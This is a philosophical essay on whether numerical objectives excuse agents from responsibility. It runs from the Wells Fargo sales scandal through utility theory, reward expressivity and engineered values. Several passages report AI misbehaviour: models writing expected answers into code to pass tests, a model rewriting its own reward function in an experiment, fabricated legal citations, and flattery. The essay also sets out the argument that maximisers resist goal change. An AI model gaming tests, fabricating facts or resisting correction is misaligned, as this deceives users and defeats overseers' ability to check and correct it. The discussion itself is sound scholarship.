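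Thousands of employees met their goals by cheating. They forged signatures, opened credit cards in customers' names and created PINs for debit cards that customers had not requested. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Between 2002 and 2016 the bank opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts or products. In its 2016 order the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, counted 1,534,280 deposit accounts that staff might have opened without customers' permission and funded by moving customers' own money.

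The bank also used other measures. It tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, as a sign of whether they wanted them, and that share fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. From 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if the share was too low. Some employees responded with "simulated funding", moving money into a new account to make it look wanted. A regional head told a manager to keep the share above the required 87.5 per cent but warned him about the "opportunity costs" of getting every account funded. Staff also entered false telephone numbers so that the bank's customer surveys would not reach people who might complain. Goodhart's law applied to the measures of quality as well, so adding measures did not solve the problem while the pressure to sell remained.

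### What each level said

The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations into employees who had left over sales misconduct. Most of those employees admitted what they had done, and many said they did it because of pressure to sell. They seldom mentioned bonuses, which were small. In early 2012 about nine qualifying sales a day earned a banker $250 a quarter, and thirteen earned $800. Fear of a bad review or dismissal seems to have mattered more, so the banker in the table, who wants only the extra £20, is a simplification.

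Several regional leaders complained to their superiors that many of the new accounts were "junk" and asked the division to stop counting second current accounts towards the goals. Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region until 2009, at first shared the division's enthusiasm. In a 2007 email about her region's percentages she wrote, "I hate numbers that start with 9!" Five years later she wrote that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good and apologised for having boasted about hers. We can't tell from two emails whether she had really adopted the ranking as one of her own values or was only ambitious, but she plainly came to see it as a mistake.

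In 2004, three years before she took over the Community Bank, Carrie Tolstedt told John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank which looked at "one metric alone" would encourage worthless sales. By 2012 her own risk officer was wondering why she was preparing a plan that everyone knew was unattainable. A colleague replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

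When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff each year for sales violations, he and Tolstedt took it as good news because it seemed to show that the other 99 per cent were honest. But the 1 per cent included only staff the bank had caught. At that rate, the bank would dismiss about 5 per cent of the workforce over five years. Stumpf later told Congress that he was "fully accountable".

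Wells Fargo's independent directors blamed the sales culture and the way the division managed performance. They found that Tolstedt had played down the problem and that the board did not learn the number of dismissals until September 2016. They also criticised themselves, mainly for accepting vague assurances and for not pressing Stumpf harder to replace her. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had, with minor exceptions, ignored the board's central role. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called their investigation independent in name only.

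### Who paid

| Who | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Over 5,300 employees, almost all in branches | Dismissed between 2011 and 2016 |
| Four senior officers of the Community Bank, including Freeman | Dismissed in February 2017 |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Left in July 2016; lost about $66 million in shares and options |
| John Stumpf | Resigned in October 2016; lost about $69 million in shares and past pay |
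| Eight other top executives | Lost about $32 million in pay between them |

The bank itself paid regulators $185 million in September 2016, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017). In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the criminal and civil investigations, and accepted that the facts it had admitted were enough to establish two crimes, making false bank records and identity theft. Of this, $500 million was for investors the bank had harmed, according to Paul, Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it complied with the agreement for three years, but they kept the right to charge individuals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, announced in January 2020 that Stumpf would pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt pleaded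 guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination.

### Blaming the number

Nearly everyone at Wells Fargo could claim with some truth that the sales goals were to blame. As the goals became harder to reach, allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in one quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and they fell after the bank slowed the growth of its goals. The bank was also tightening its controls by then, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed to the fall. Still, the same cheating appeared in branch after branch, which makes it hard to believe that only a few dishonest employees were to blame.

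But Tolstedt and her head of planning chose the goals, kept them after years of warnings, and held up the head of the Arizona region as an example, even though that region's staff were pushing duplicate accounts on customers. They are responsible for this whatever the number was. A banker who forged a signature is responsible for the forgery, but she has a partial excuse if she had good reason to think she would otherwise lose her job. Tolstedt did not have that excuse. The directors made a similar distinction when they spared senior managers who had made reasonable efforts to challenge the goals.

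Jensen could fairly reply that Wells Fargo was maximising the wrong thing, since he recommended long-run value and the bank's shares lost about $7.8 billion after the settlements of 2016. But nobody in a branch can observe long-run value from day to day, so a company that pursues it needs more immediate measures for its staff, and those are open to the same abuse. The cross-sell metric also did not help shareholders judge the people who worked for them. The bank reported a record cross-sell figure in 2013, up 0.11, but 0.04 of that rise came from adding a new product to the count without telling investors, and the rest came from accounts and products that customers had not used for at least a year.

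The sales count made some people easier to hold to account. Each false account was recorded as an employee's sale, so investigators could often find out who had opened it. No such record existed for the decision to keep raising the goals. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people more senior than a branch manager left as a result of investigations into sales misconduct.

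## What a numerical objective does and does not rule out

The cross-sell metric never determined Carrie Tolstedt's decisions, since she could have lowered the sales goals in any year. People often say that a number does determine a machine's decisions, and infer that the machine cannot be responsible for them. They might mean that somebody could *describe* the machine's choices as maximising some quantity, that engineers *trained* the machine by adjusting it until some quantity rose, or that the machine *calculates* a score for each option and takes the highest.

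The hospital's program calculates which option scores highest, using weights that an administrator typed in rather than weights learned in training. Developers raised a score when they trained the language model that drafts letters to patients' families, but the model doesn't usually write several letters and score them before sending one. The committee maximises only in the sense that someone could describe its choices that way, as they could anyone's.

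### Preferences that fit one number

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each outcome can sum up an agent's preferences. Their theorem covers choices between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known chances. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions, which are roughly these:

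- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

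An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. We can choose the zero point and the size of the unit, as we can with temperature, but the agent's preferences determine everything else about the utilities.

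A doctor could find a patient's utilities by asking about her preferences. Suppose full recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, and the patient is indifferent between a permanent limp and an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full recovery and a 10 per cent chance of death. The limp then has a utility of 0.9. A second operation offers a 70 per cent chance of full recovery, a 20 per cent chance of the limp and a 10 per cent chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88, which is less than 0.9, so if she meets the four conditions she will prefer the limp. The numbers summarise her preferences, even if she has never calculated an expected utility.

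The hospital's committee violates completeness whenever it faces a hard choice. The theorem assumes completeness but doesn't show that reasonable people's preferences must be complete. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theorem without this assumption in 1962. People violate other conditions too. For example, many violate independence in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais.

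None of this determines whether an agent is responsible for its choices. A surgeon whose preferences met all four conditions would be unusually consistent, but if she operated while drunk, we would blame her as much as anyone else.

### Any behaviour fits some function

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a simple way to make any fixed pattern of behaviour optimal, by giving the agent +1 whenever it follows the pattern and −1 whenever it doesn't. We can write a reward function like this for the committee, with +1 for every decision it has made, including those it reached after quarrelling and changing its mind. The committee has maximised this function perfectly. The administrator who gave the bed to the donor's nephew has also perfectly maximised a function of this kind, but that doesn't excuse his choice.

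This is consistent with the theorem that some preferences fit no function, because the theorem holds the description of the outcomes fixed. Suppose the committee picks plan A over plan B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday, and C over A on Wednesday. We can't fit these choices by giving each plan one number, but we can by giving separate numbers to "A on Monday", "B on Tuesday" and so on.

Economists make utility functions useful by restricting what the numbers can depend on. Wang describes a shopper who takes three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges. An economist can write a utility function that scores the first basket higher and use it to predict what she will buy next week. The prediction could be wrong, so the function has some empirical content, but it doesn't describe what went on in her head when she chose.

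We cannot excuse anyone, or conclude that a machine is a mere tool, just because we can describe a system's choices as maximising something. If a numerical objective rules out responsibility, the reason must lie in how the system makes its choices.

### Sarma's argument that optimisers are instruments

In the preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) accepts that one can redescribe any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, as optimisation. Her argument is about what she calls *constitutive* optimisers, in which maximising an objective function determines every internal step and every output. Chief executives who chase earnings are not constitutive optimisers, because they could still stop when the next step would be fraud. Sarma thinks that language models trained on human feedback are constitutive optimisers, and that norms therefore cannot bind them.

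Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. An engineer can enforce a rule, such as "Do not print this word", with a filter. A norm, such as "Do not assert what you lack the evidence for", applies in situations that nobody has listed. A recording and a witness may both indicate that the defendant was at the scene, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Sarma thinks the lawyers mistakenly treated ChatGPT as a witness, when it was more like a recording.

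Sarma argues that norms can bind a system only if it treats some limits as closed to trade-offs and can stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score higher. Training on human feedback, she argues, prevents both. People rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score. They then adjust the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. This puts accuracy, politeness and safety on the same scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma says, the model will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. And if the model always produces the highest-scoring answer, it never really stops, because it refuses only when a refusal scores highest.

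She concludes that such systems are instruments because of their mathematics, not their scale, and that all the responsibility stays with the people who build and use them. We can check the mathematical part of her argument separately.

### A limit that one number can keep

Suppose the staff want the program never to override a refusal, so they raise the penalty for doing so from 1 to 2. Before the penalty, total scores run from 0 to 1. The best plan that overrides a refusal now scores −1 and the worst plan that respects every refusal scores 0, so no gain in survival or fairness can make up for the penalty.

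Sarma's example works only because satisfaction can reach 101 points. If it could never exceed 50, the system would always choose accuracy. Placing two values on one scale therefore does not mean that a system will trade one for the other, since that depends on how many points each can contribute.

The penalty no longer rules out every override of a valid refusal when the program has to deal with risk. Suppose plan A scores 0.68 but carries some chance of overriding a valid refusal because a file may be out of date, while plan B scores 0.63 with no such risk. The expected penalty is 2 multiplied by that chance, so the program still picks plan A if the chance is below 1 in 40. With a penalty of 200, it picks plan A if the chance is below 1 in 4,000. For any finite penalty, there is some chance small enough that the program still picks plan A. An infinite penalty would give every plan with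 the slightest risk of an override a score of minus infinity, so if all the plans carried some risk, the program could not rank them. Sarma is right here to call infinite penalties mathematically unstable.

But responsible people also accept small risks of this kind. The committee can never be sure that the hospital hasn't lost a patient's written refusal, and it still keeps the hospital open.

### A priority that no number can represent

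Some priorities do not fit on a single scale. Suppose the hospital always prefers the plan with better survival and uses fairness only to break exact ties, and that each quantity can take any value between 0 and 1. Then no function that gives each plan a single real number can rank the plans correctly. The standard proof, usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu, has four steps.

1. Assume that such a function exists. Pick any level of survival, such as 0.8, and compare two plans at that level, one with fairness 0 and one with fairness 1. The fairer plan is better, so its number is higher, and there is an interval between the two numbers.
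2. Do the same for every level of survival. Each level now has its own interval.
3. These intervals never overlap. The least fair plan at a higher level of survival still beats the fairest plan at a lower level, so the whole of its interval lies further up the number line.
4. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction. Choose one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, no two levels of survival get the same fraction. But mathematicians can list all the fractions in a sequence, and Georg Cantor proved that nobody can list all the numbers between 0 and 1 in this way. There are too few fractions to go round, so the function cannot exist.

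This counts against Sarma more than for her. She defines values as commensurable if one can map them onto a single number, and on that definition survival and fairness are not commensurable here. Yet a program of a few lines could follow the ordering by comparing survival first, and fairness only if the survival figures were equal. Sarma objects that such an ordering has a hidden threshold, the point at which the system stops improving the first value and turns to the second. Many engineers do use thresholds like this, for instance by treating any survival above 0.95 as good enough. A strict priority has none, because fairness counts only when survival is exactly equal.

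The proof requires infinitely many levels of survival. With finitely many options, a large enough weight on survival reproduces the priority. Suppose the staff record survival to two decimal places, so the smallest difference is 0.01, and fairness can differ by at most 1. A weight of 101 on survival makes the smallest difference worth 1.01, which is more than any difference in fairness. If the staff start recording survival to three decimal places, they have to raise the weight, for example to 1,001.

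| Survival | Fairness | Total with a weight of 101 | Total with a weight of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.40 | 81.200 | 801.200 |
| 0.801 | 0.00 | 80.901 | 801.801 |
| 0.810 | 0.00 | 81.810 | 810.810 |

With a weight of 101, the plan in the first row beats the plan in the second, which breaks the priority. With a weight of 1,001 it doesn't. A real computer stores only so many digits, so in practice some weight will always work. (Whether anyone should want the result is another matter, since the program now gives up all fairness for one extra survivor in a thousand.)

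### Limits outside the score

The staff could also keep refusals out of the score. The program would first discard every plan that overrides a refusal, then score the rest. Engineers call this *constrained optimisation*. It usually gives the same answer as a large penalty, but the two can differ, for example when both patients have refused intensive care. With a penalty of 2, plan A then scores −1.32 and plan B −1.37, so the program picks plan A and overrides a refusal. With the constraint, the program has no plans left to score, and the staff can set it to stop and call a doctor.

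Other constraints apply to averages. A hospital might want to save as many patients as possible without overspending on average. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break the independence condition. Suppose policy A saves 10 patients and breaks even, policy B saves 14 and overspends by £1 million, and policy C saves 5 and underspends by £1 million. The hospital prefers A to B because B breaks the budget. Now suppose it must choose between two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. The first saves 7.5 patients on average, while the second saves 9.5 and breaks even on average, so the hospital prefers the second. No utility function can represent these preferences, even though the hospital reaches them using only arithmetic.

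Sarma discusses constraints in an appendix, where she replies that a filter manages a system from outside and that engineers need one precisely because the optimiser cannot govern itself. She adds that a system bound by norms would recognise the principle behind a limit, while a constrained optimiser only avoids the items on a list. This last point is good, and it matches what Fischer and Ravizza would say about a program that marks down overrides because somebody ticked a box. But the trouble is then that the program doesn't understand refusals, and it would understand them no better if it had no score and followed a checklist instead.

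The first half is weaker because what counts as "outside" depends on where we draw the boundary. The filter and the scoring rule may be in the same file, and the staff would call the whole thing the program. Sarma acknowledges that a system could combine an optimiser with another component, and that whether that component really governs the system depends on the design.

Her second condition, the ability to stop, rests on a regress argument. Suppose a system checks itself by reasoning about whether something has gone wrong. If its reasoning is faulty, the check may be faulty too, so it needs another check, and so on. Sarma concludes that an alarm must interrupt the system without relying on reasoning. She compares it to the pain that makes us pull a hand off a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs.

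However, an alarm that involves no reasoning can also fail, as when people feel pain in an amputated limb. Sarma's alarm therefore doesn't provide a guarantee, and if we don't need one, an imperfect check by reasoning may be good enough. Pulling a hand off a stove is also an odd model for responsible conduct, since nobody would think of praising or blaming us for it. Sarma could reply that the alarm only creates a pause in which judgement can begin, but then the judgement would be what makes the agent responsible.

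### Goals that no reward expresses

Designers of learning systems often write down what they want as a reward for each step. Such a reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) asks whether a designer, Alice, can always find a Markov reward that gets a learning system, Bob, to do the task she has in mind, and proves that she cannot always do so. For example, if Bob moves around a grid and Alice wants him to keep going in one direction, whether left, right, up or down, no Markov reward makes those four behaviours better than all the others.

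A smaller case with the same structure is easy to check. A robot visits ward 1 and then ward 2, and it must take tea to one and coffee to the other, either way round. The reward depends only on the ward and the drink:

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Ward 2 | *c* | *d* |

The two acceptable rounds score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The two unacceptable ones, all tea and all coffee, score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable rounds cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers we choose.

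In another of the paper's examples, two behaviours differ only in a situation that never comes up. No reward can rank one above the other, because the system earns the same under both. We often care about such differences in people. A doctor who would override a patient's refusal of treatment is worse than one who wouldn't, even if neither has ever had a patient refuse.

Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable behaviours in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they found some sets that no Markov reward could express, so the problem also arises outside contrived cases. They devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

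Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express, treating a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over everything that might happen. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth. Roughly, if the same step comes before two different futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a fixed factor but must not reverse it. In symbols, the utility of a whole history is

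*u*(step, then the rest) = *r*(step) + *γ*(step) × *u*(the rest),

where *r* is the reward for the step and *γ* is a number from 0 to 1. The robot's task breaks this fifth condition. After tea in ward 1, coffee is the better drink for ward 2, and after coffee in ward 1, tea is better, so one of those first steps must reverse the order.

We can fix this by letting the reward depend on what the robot delivered earlier. If a reward can depend on the whole history, the four original conditions are enough, because we can set the reward for each step equal to the rise in utility it brings. The robot's task can therefore be measured, and is hard to express only because the reward leaves out the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further kinds of task, including *modal* ones, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does.

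Incomplete preferences are different, since giving the robot a memory does not make them complete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a goal written as a reward must meet all five conditions, which leaves no room for values that cannot be compared. Goodman is therefore right that hard choices are a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, if the hypothesis covers the goals of people who find choices hard. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the five conditions as having settled the hypothesis on its own terms. But these results concern one way of writing down a goal. *Three Dogmas* recommends that researchers be open to others, and mentions constraints and goals written in formal logic. Neither would make the robot more responsible for the tea.

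### Reward as a training signal

Even when designers can express a goal as a reward, the system they train may not pursue that reward. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, assumes that it will. She argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure it brings, with reward in place of pleasure. She writes that the system maximises whatever reward it is given and cannot change its goal.

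*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it pursue reward. In the training methods Turner has in mind, the system tries something, the training software assigns the result a number, called the reward, and the software then adjusts the system to make it more likely to repeat what earned a high number. The reward causes the adjustment, but the system need not represent or want it. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If engineers rewarded a robot for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward some other way.

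Suppose the hospital trains a new system to allocate beds and rewards it whenever nobody complains. The system might learn to treat patients well. It might also learn to favour patients with large families, who complain the most, or to avoid one doctor whose patients happened to complain during training. We can't tell which from the reward alone. After training, the staff switch the reward off, and the system carries on as before even if complaints double. *Two notions of a goal* draws a similar distinction between the measure of success that shapes an agent and the states of the world that the agent tries to bring about. Only the second still applies in a system that has finished training, whereas people keep learning while they act.

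Turner later limited his claim to a family of methods called model-free policy gradients, which includes one that developers have often used to train language models. Other systems come closer to what Roff describes. In Q-learning, which Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, the system learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and after training it normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It is therefore trained to maximise reward and also chooses actions by calculating which will bring the most, though its estimates may be wrong.

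The evidence on language models is mixed. When developers reward them for writing code that passes a set of tests, some models write the expected answers into the code. This shows that they exploit badly designed tasks, but they might do so either to get reward or because they have learned to treat passing the tests as the task. In an experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers at Anthropic led a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials, which suggests that reward wasn't its main aim. However, language models learn about reward from text before this kind of training begins, and a model that understood its training well enough might find that aiming at reward worked better than aiming at the task. Turner now thinks this outcome more likely than he did in 2022.

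In ordinary use, a trained language model produces its answer without consulting the reward model, which is a serious problem for Sarma's claim that such models are constitutive optimisers. Sarma writes that a disposition to refuse harmful requests is "by definition, a weighted component of the reward function", but the developers used the reward function to produce the disposition. The disposition is in the trained network, and one has to study the network to find out how it works. Some systems do generate several answers and send the one that a scoring model rates highest, and her description fits those better.

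Sarma responds to the objection that people are optimisers too, because natural selection optimised them for leaving descendants. She answers that selection shaped our minds, but the mechanisms it produced run by their own logic and do not calculate how many descendants each act will bring. Turner says much the same about reward and trained models. If the answer works for people, Sarma needs a further reason why it fails for language models.

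Sarma might point out that models flatter users, invent sources, and drop their refusals when someone words a request cleverly enough. She thinks that outside observers can never prove that a system has the capacity to stop at a limit, but that failures like these can prove that it doesn't. Yet people fail in the same ways, and she holds that they keep the capacity even when they don't use it. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees acted dishonestly to make sales, some for years, and nobody infers that they were unable to stop.

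## Where an agent's values come from, and whether it can change them

A hospital could replace its program with a machine that understands why refusals matter, explains its priorities and stops when a patient objects. Engineers would still have chosen the machine's values. Some philosophers think this alone would prevent it from being responsible, because nobody should have to answer for values that someone else gave them. Others think it matters more whether the machine can now change those values.

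### Values that someone else installed

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two equally talented philosophers at one university. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to think that philosophy deserves it. Beth has other interests and works less. The dean wants more from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, endorses her new priorities.

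Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to treat Ann and Beth differently, since each wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her love of philosophy. Mele thinks they differ because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she practically cannot shed. Ann may also be unable to shed hers, but she took part in acquiring them.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele describes an agent who was designed before he had any personality to override. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote would lead to it, assembles that zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman. The woman's son, Ernie, grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later he weighs his options carefully and does what Diana planned. If Ernie is not responsible, it is hard to see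 how anyone else in his universe could be, since earlier causes fixed their choices just as firmly. Mele presents this argument without endorsing its conclusion.

Derk Pereboom does accept that conclusion and argues for it with four stories about Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In every story, Plum endorses his motives and can respond to reasons.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from a distance and make him reason selfishly when he decides to kill her.
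2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, as he does now.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so strictly in early childhood that he reasons in the same way.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe, and his selfish reasoning results from ordinary causes.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control his brain. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring stories could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so the ordinary Plum is not responsible either. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction, starting with the ordinary Plum, who looks like any other murderer. If we are confident in blaming him, perhaps we should reconsider our verdict on the Plum whose brain is controlled.

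A machine that an operator steers from moment to moment is like the Plum under remote control, and we would naturally blame the operator. A machine that engineers train and then leave alone is more like the Plum who was programmed at the start of his life, or the one whose family drilled him. Most of us are much less sure who is to blame in those two cases.

### Robots with engineered values

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, apply Mele's account to robots. They argue that even if a robot had every ability that moral agency requires, its history would deprive it of the autonomy it needs to be responsible, because people engineered the values it acts on. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also stress design when they define an *agentic tool* as a system that can pursue goals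 with some autonomy while its objectives "remain grounded in human design and use". They intend the term not to imply moral responsibility.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that designers can build moral values into systems that make decisions. This contradicts the possible objection that a robot has no values of its own for its history to undermine. They define values by their function, which is to rank possible outcomes and motivate choices. They cite tests in text-based games, where artificial agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. Hakli and Mäkelä could accept all this, since their complaint is that designers put the values there.

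Their argument is less convincing about robots than Mele's is about Beth. The brainwashers wronged Beth by overriding the view she already had of how to live. A newly built robot has no earlier view for its engineer to override, so in this respect it is more like Ernie or a newborn baby. Babies don't choose their parents, their language or their early moral training, but we eventually hold them responsible anyway.

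Defenders of the argument therefore need to explain what is wrong with engineering that isn't also wrong with upbringing. Having a purpose doesn't distinguish engineers from parents, since many parents are determined to raise a pious child or a doctor. Precise control over the result might, since a child argues back, makes friends her parents dislike and ends up with values that nobody planned. But developers of language models don't have precise control either, because a trained system need not pursue what they rewarded.

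### Whether history matters at all

Replying to Fischer in 2002, Frankfurt held that a person's responsibility depends on whether she identifies with the motives she acts on now, not on how she acquired them. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thinks it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's deliberate scheme. On his view, if Beth is brainwashed and wholeheartedly starts neglecting her friends the week after, she is responsible for neglecting them.

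If brainwashers had made a gentle woman cruel overnight and she hurt someone at breakfast, most people would blame the brainwashers. It is easier to hold her responsible ten years later, when she has had many chances to notice what she is like. Fischer and Ravizza can explain why time matters. On their account, the process behind someone's acts becomes her own when she comes to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for other people's reactions to it. Her view of herself must be based on evidence in the right way, as a child's is when she learns that her tantrums upset people. They include this requirement partly to exclude cases where a scientist has implanted someone's view of herself, so engineers could not satisfy it just by programming a robot to accept blame.

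Suppose Beth reviews her values after those ten years. She decides that philosophy is worth her mornings but not her friendships, and keeps her remaining values because she still thinks they are good. It seems natural to call those values hers, although she must have used some standard to review them, and the brainwashers may have installed that too. Similarly, Ernie reflects before he acts, but Diana foresaw every step of his reflection.

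The same is true of ordinary people, who criticise their upbringing with standards they got from it. A girl whose parents taught her to be honest may later judge them by that standard, if she learns that they made their money dishonestly. Her parents gave her the standard but did not control how she would apply it. So it seems that later revision can make installed values someone's own, provided that the revision could have gone against the people who installed them. History then matters indirectly, because those people may have a motive to prevent such revision. The dean has a motive to keep Beth from ever finding her hours too long, and a company that sells a machine may have a similar motive to keep the machine from revising its purpose.

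### Why a maximiser keeps its goal

A machine might be unable to turn against its makers' values even if nobody had tried to prevent it. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, sets out a well-known argument that an agent maximising a fixed goal will never choose to change that goal.

Suppose the hospital's machine maximises U, a score for survival, and could rewrite itself to maximise V, a score for patients' comfort. It predicts that keeping U will score 100 on U, while switching will score 20 on U and 500 on V. It makes this choice using U alone, so it compares 100 with 20 and keeps U. No V score, however high, would change the decision, because the machine does not yet maximise V.

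The argument shows only that the machine will reject changes that would lead to a worse result on U. Suppose a donor will pay for two new wards if the machine adopts V, and the wards would raise the survival score from 100 to 130 even with the machine pursuing comfort. The machine would then adopt V, because doing so would lead to a higher survival score than keeping U.

People also refuse to switch values. A father would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to his children and fond of stamps, however much he would enjoy the stamps afterwards. He judges the pill by the love he has now, and nobody would think him less responsible for that. But his love can also change in response to criticism. If his daughter tells him that his constant help has left her afraid to do anything alone, he may realise that he has misunderstood what it is to love her well. The machine can use a nurse's criticism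 to get more U, but it cannot treat the criticism as a reason to think that U was the wrong thing to maximise.

### Totschnig's reply

Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, denies that a truly intelligent agent would be stuck like this. According to Dennis, he regards a machine with a fixed final goal as only weakly autonomous, because it can choose its means but not its ends. A fully autonomous agent can use its values to change its goals. Totschnig also argues that such an agent would have a complex understanding of its goals. He is criticising the well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can into paper clips. Like the philosopher Steve Petersen, he finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that could not rethink what counts as a paper clip, perhaps by considering what paper clips are for.

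For example, the hospital's machine will eventually have to decide whether a patient has survived if their heart beats on a ventilator but their brain has permanently stopped working. If its definition of survival doesn't cover the case, the machine can't settle it by maximising survival. It might consider why people wanted patients to survive, and then it would be doing something like what Taylor describes, trying to find a better expression of a purpose it had only partly grasped. But a badly written definition could cover the case and give the wrong answer, and the machine might follow it with great ingenuity. Like Totschnig, Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that rigid, but she doubts that this proves none could exist.

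She gives two reasons for thinking that machines may change their goals. The first is that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so a maximiser may change its goal by mistake after wrongly predicting that an update would leave it unchanged. This is true, but changing a goal by accident is not revising one's values. Her second reason is better. A working system can seldom calculate the best option, so it may settle for one that is good enough. If the hospital's machine accepts anything that scores at least 15 by U, it can keep its goal, which scores 100, or switch, which scores 20. Even if it switched, the reason would not be that it had found something wrong with U.

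Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a goal that can change. She imagines a machine that makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then turns to something that would benefit people more. Totschnig would presumably answer that the machine still has a fixed top goal, the good of humanity. Dennis replies that most people would happily call such a machine autonomous. The example of the convinced utilitarian doctor supports her view, since the doctor is responsible even if her highest standard never changes. But a machine with a fixed top goal may lack the doctor's ability to understand an objection to that goal.

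### A machine designed to reconsider

Designers could try to build a *free agent*, a machine that can change its own values. They give it a starting evaluation, which assigns a number to each situation it might bring about, and it tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. It also has a workspace in which it can reason, much as people picture or rehearse things in their heads. It learns to use this workspace because reasoning helps it reach situations with higher numbers. From time to time it also reasons about the evaluation itself and may change the numbers, as a believer who loses her faith stops valuing prayer.

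One could still describe the whole process as maximising a single fixed function, but one could describe the hospital's committee that way too. A more troubling problem is that the designers choose both the starting evaluation and the way the agent learns to reason. Instead of a safe goal, they have to pick a safe process for arriving at one, which may be harder. The agent might also never reconsider its starting evaluation. If its surroundings are so simple that reasoning brings no advantage, it will not learn to reason and will keep acting on that evaluation.

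Developers could try a cruder version with language models by asking a model what training objective would make a model's answers more ethical, then training a new model with the objective it suggests. Something has certainly changed its own objective, but it is unclear whether that is the model, its successor or the company that ran the training.

### Three ways for a language model to change

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, insists that we say where a system begins and ends before we say that it changed itself. Suppose the hospital asks a language model to allocate beds, and a nurse persuades it during one conversation that fairness deserves more weight. Its later answers in that conversation may change, but the conversation doesn't normally alter the trained network, so another nurse who opens a new conversation has to make the argument again.

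Developers make a more lasting change when they retrain the model. If we count only the model as the system, someone else has changed it. We could include the developers' training software in the system and say that the system changed itself, but Koch points out that defining the system more broadly gives the model no new power.

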